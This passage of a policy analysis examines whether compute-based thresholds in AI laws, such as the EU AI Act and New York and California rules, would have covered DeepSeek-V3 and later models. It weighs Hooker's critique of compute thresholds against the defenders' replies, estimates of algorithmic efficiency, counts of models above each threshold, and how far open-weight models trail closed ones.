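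Revenue is harder to estimate. 虎嗅网's *DeepSeek、智谱与Kimi，竞争前沿生存空间* (2026) puts the combined annualised revenue of DeepSeek and two Chinese competitors at about 2 billion dollars, so DeepSeek's share could be above or below 500 million. It also reports that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, hoped to spend a funding round of about 50 billion yuan (roughly 7 billion dollars) within six months. So a spending test would be more likely than a revenue test to cover DeepSeek today, though not necessarily in 2024.

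New York's distillation rule would not have covered DeepSeek-V3, as its sponsor Alex Bores acknowledged. The model learned some of its reasoning from an internal model in DeepSeek's own R1 series. Epoch AI estimates that a later R1 version took 4 × 10^24 FLOP, far below the 10^26 that the rule required of the original model. Based on the estimate in the table, copying GPT-4o would not have counted either. Meeting the rule's cost condition also depended on the price of chip time, because at less than 1.79 dollars per chip-hour DeepSeek-V3 would have cost less than the 5-million-dollar threshold.

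The EU Act was most likely to cover DeepSeek-V3 through designation by the Commission. Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* points out that a distilled model below 10^25 FLOP can still qualify under the Act through indicators and benchmarks. But the Commission could not designate models until August 2025. By then GPT-5 scored 150 on Epoch AI's index and even DeepSeek's newer R1 scored 142, so it would have been harder to argue that DeepSeek-V3 matched the most advanced models.

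The Center for AI Policy's 2024 model bill, with its much lower threshold of 10^24 FLOP, would have required registration and monthly tests, but it would also have covered many smaller developers.

### Hooker's case against compute

Hooker argued five months before DeepSeek-V3's release that the link between compute and risk was uncertain and changing quickly. Cleaner data, better training methods, new model designs and distillation let developers get more capability from the same amount of training compute. A model can also do better by generating several answers, reasoning at length or searching for information, none of which adds to its training compute. Hooker cites an estimate that some of these run-time techniques bring gains of 5 to 20 times.

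Much of the evidence for Hooker's argument comes from a public ranking of open models. In two years, the best daily scores of models with at most 13 billion parameters rose from an average of about 39% to 77%. Meta's Llama 3 8B easily beat the older Falcon 180B, which has more than 20 times as many parameters. These comparisons show that small models overtake older large ones, but not that they beat the best large models of the same year. DeepSeek-V3 is stronger evidence because it came out only five months after Meta's Llama 3.1 and beat it on most tests.

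Hooker also objects that a model's training compute doesn't show whether it has had safety training. This matters little if the threshold is used only to choose which models to examine, since the examination can take safety training into account.

As a replacement, Hooker proposes a threshold that adjusts automatically to a percentile of the models released each year, together with an index of several risk measures. *The Limits of Thresholds*, published by Cohere, Hooker's employer at the time, also recommends dynamic thresholds. But where a percentile falls depends on how many small models are released. A law covering the top 5% of 400 models would cover 20. If developers released 400 more small models, it would cover 40, even though the leading models had not changed. Developers also could not know the threshold before training.

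### The replies, and whether the largest runs still lead

Defenders of compute thresholds argue that efficiency gains also help the largest developers. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) separates two effects. The access effect lets more developers reach a given capability, while the performance effect lets every developer get more capability from the same budget. Suppose a new method makes each operation ten times as useful. A developer with 10^24 FLOP can now do what used to take 10^25, and one with 10^26 can do what used to take 10^27. The largest investor in compute therefore reaches a new capability first.

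Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* concludes that dangerous abilities will probably appear first in the models trained with the most compute. On this view, DeepSeek-V3 does not show that the threshold failed, because it largely matched abilities that other companies' models already had. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) adds that compute and cost may be the only workable proxies until governments can evaluate models well themselves, and that a duty such as registration does little harm if it covers too many models.

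Some of the later evidence supports the defenders. According to Epoch AI, every model at the frontier of its capability index since 2023 has come from the United States, where the largest developers are. Chinese developers have also returned to larger training runs. 虎嗅网 reports that Moonshot put much more weight on pre-training for Kimi K3 than for its predecessors, and that the model raised the size of Chinese open models to about 3 trillion parameters.

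But the largest training run does not always produce the best model. Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's Grok 4 took 5 × 10^26 FLOP in 2025 and that GPT-5, released a month later, took 6.6 × 10^25. GPT-5 scored slightly higher, 150 to 147. Both compute figures are speculative, but they would have to be badly wrong for GPT-5 to have used more compute than Grok 4.

The strongest evidence against the 10^26 threshold comes from Anthropic. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed on 4 December 2026 that less than 10^26 FLOP was used to train most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier. He credited better algorithms for much of the recent progress. The earlier rough projection that the largest runs would reach about 10^27 FLOP by autumn 2026 is therefore a poor guide to how much compute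 leading models need.

This undermines the claim that a threshold of 10^26 covers the first model to reach a capability. In California, Anthropic needs only one model above the threshold to remain a large frontier developer, so it probably keeps its company-wide duties. But it does not have to publish the report required for each new frontier model if a Claude model is below 10^26, even if that model is the most capable in the world.

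McCandlish also said that relying on the threshold had left the attack on Hugging Face outside regulation. California's definition of a safety incident would have excluded the attack anyway. McCandlish's support for a threshold of 10^25 has some credibility because Anthropic expects the lower threshold to affect it more than most competitors.

### How fast efficiency improves

Researchers disagree about how quickly AI algorithms are improving. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reviews an estimate that language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, and a criticism that the true figure may be about ten times lower. The two figures imply that efficiency multiplied by about 2.5 or 2 each year. At those rates, a capability that first required 10^26 operations would be achievable roughly four to five years later with a training run the size of DeepSeek-V3's.

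Recent models have closed the gap much faster. DeepSeek-V3.2, released in December 2025, took an estimated 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP to train and scored 146 on Epoch AI's index, four points below GPT-5, which was released four months earlier and trained with about 16 times as much compute. Distillation and better post-training may explain part of the difference in compute, so the comparison does not isolate progress in pre-training. This hardly matters for a regulator, because DeepSeek-V3.2 has the same abilities however it acquired them.

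A law could measure "effective compute", which adjusts the number of operations for the efficiency of the training method. Heim and Koessler consider this highly promising. If DeepSeek's method was 11.5 times as efficient as Meta's, DeepSeek-V3's effective compute was equivalent to 3.8 × 10^25 operations using Meta's Llama method, well above the EU threshold. But *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* found that measured progress depends on which older algorithm researchers use for comparison. A law would have to specify that algorithm, and developers could dispute the choice.

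### How many models pass each threshold

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) reports that about 30 public models had passed 10^25 FLOP by April 2025, and two had passed 10^26. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) identifies xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, as the first model in its data to pass 10^26. Both studies forecast rapid growth in the number of models above such thresholds.

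| Date | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | About 30 | 2 | Kumar and Manning |
| Start of 2027, projected | Not given here | About 30 (10 to 80) | Epoch AI |
| End of 2028, projected | 165 (103 to 306) | 81 (45 to 148) | Kumar and Manning |
| 2030, projected | Not given here | 235 (61 to 528) | Epoch AI |

The projections assume that developers will keep increasing training compute much as they have in the past. If other leading companies train as efficiently as Anthropic, fewer models will pass 10^26 operations than these studies projected.

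Existing counts of the largest models are uncertain. By mid-2025 Epoch AI had identified 33 models at or above 10^25 FLOP and another 22 that might be. Its compute estimates from benchmark scores were off by an average factor of 2.2. For example, it estimated 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP for Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B, but the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24. An outsider relying on that estimate would have wrongly concluded that the EU presumption applied.

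Kumar and Manning found that a relative threshold, covering every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run, would capture a stable number of new models, about 14 to 16 a year. But one enormous run would raise the threshold for everyone. If a company trained a mediocre model with 5 × 10^27 FLOP, the threshold would rise to 5 × 10^26, more than was used to train most of the Claude models released in 2026. Developers would also need to know the size of the largest run, which the company behind it may keep secret.

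### How long the lead lasts

Epoch AI reports that since January 2026, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. *The Epoch Brief* (2026), also from Epoch AI, says the gap had widened slightly since October 2025. The lag is longer for hacking, at six to seven months, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

A threshold that covers the first model with a dangerous ability can therefore give officials a few months' warning before a downloadable model has the same ability, but it can't ensure that the later model has any safeguards. DeepSeek-V3.2, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and Zhipu's GLM-4.7 each took an estimated 4 to 6 × 10^24 FLOP to train, so all three would fall below even the EU threshold.

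Governments can update the thresholds, as defenders of the thresholds say. The growing number of models above 10^25 is a reason to raise the EU figure, while DeepSeek and Anthropic's disclosure are reasons to lower the American one. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that the EU Act has no automatic formula for updates. The FRONTIER Act would let officials raise its threshold but not lower it.

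*NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) suggests that researchers study thresholds based on both compute and test results. A trigger that required both would still miss DeepSeek-V3 if the compute threshold stayed at 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP. A law could instead require a hacking test for every model above 10^24 FLOP and apply heavier duties only to those that reached a set score. DeepSeek would have had to run the test, but V3's published benchmark results don't show whether it would have reached the set score.
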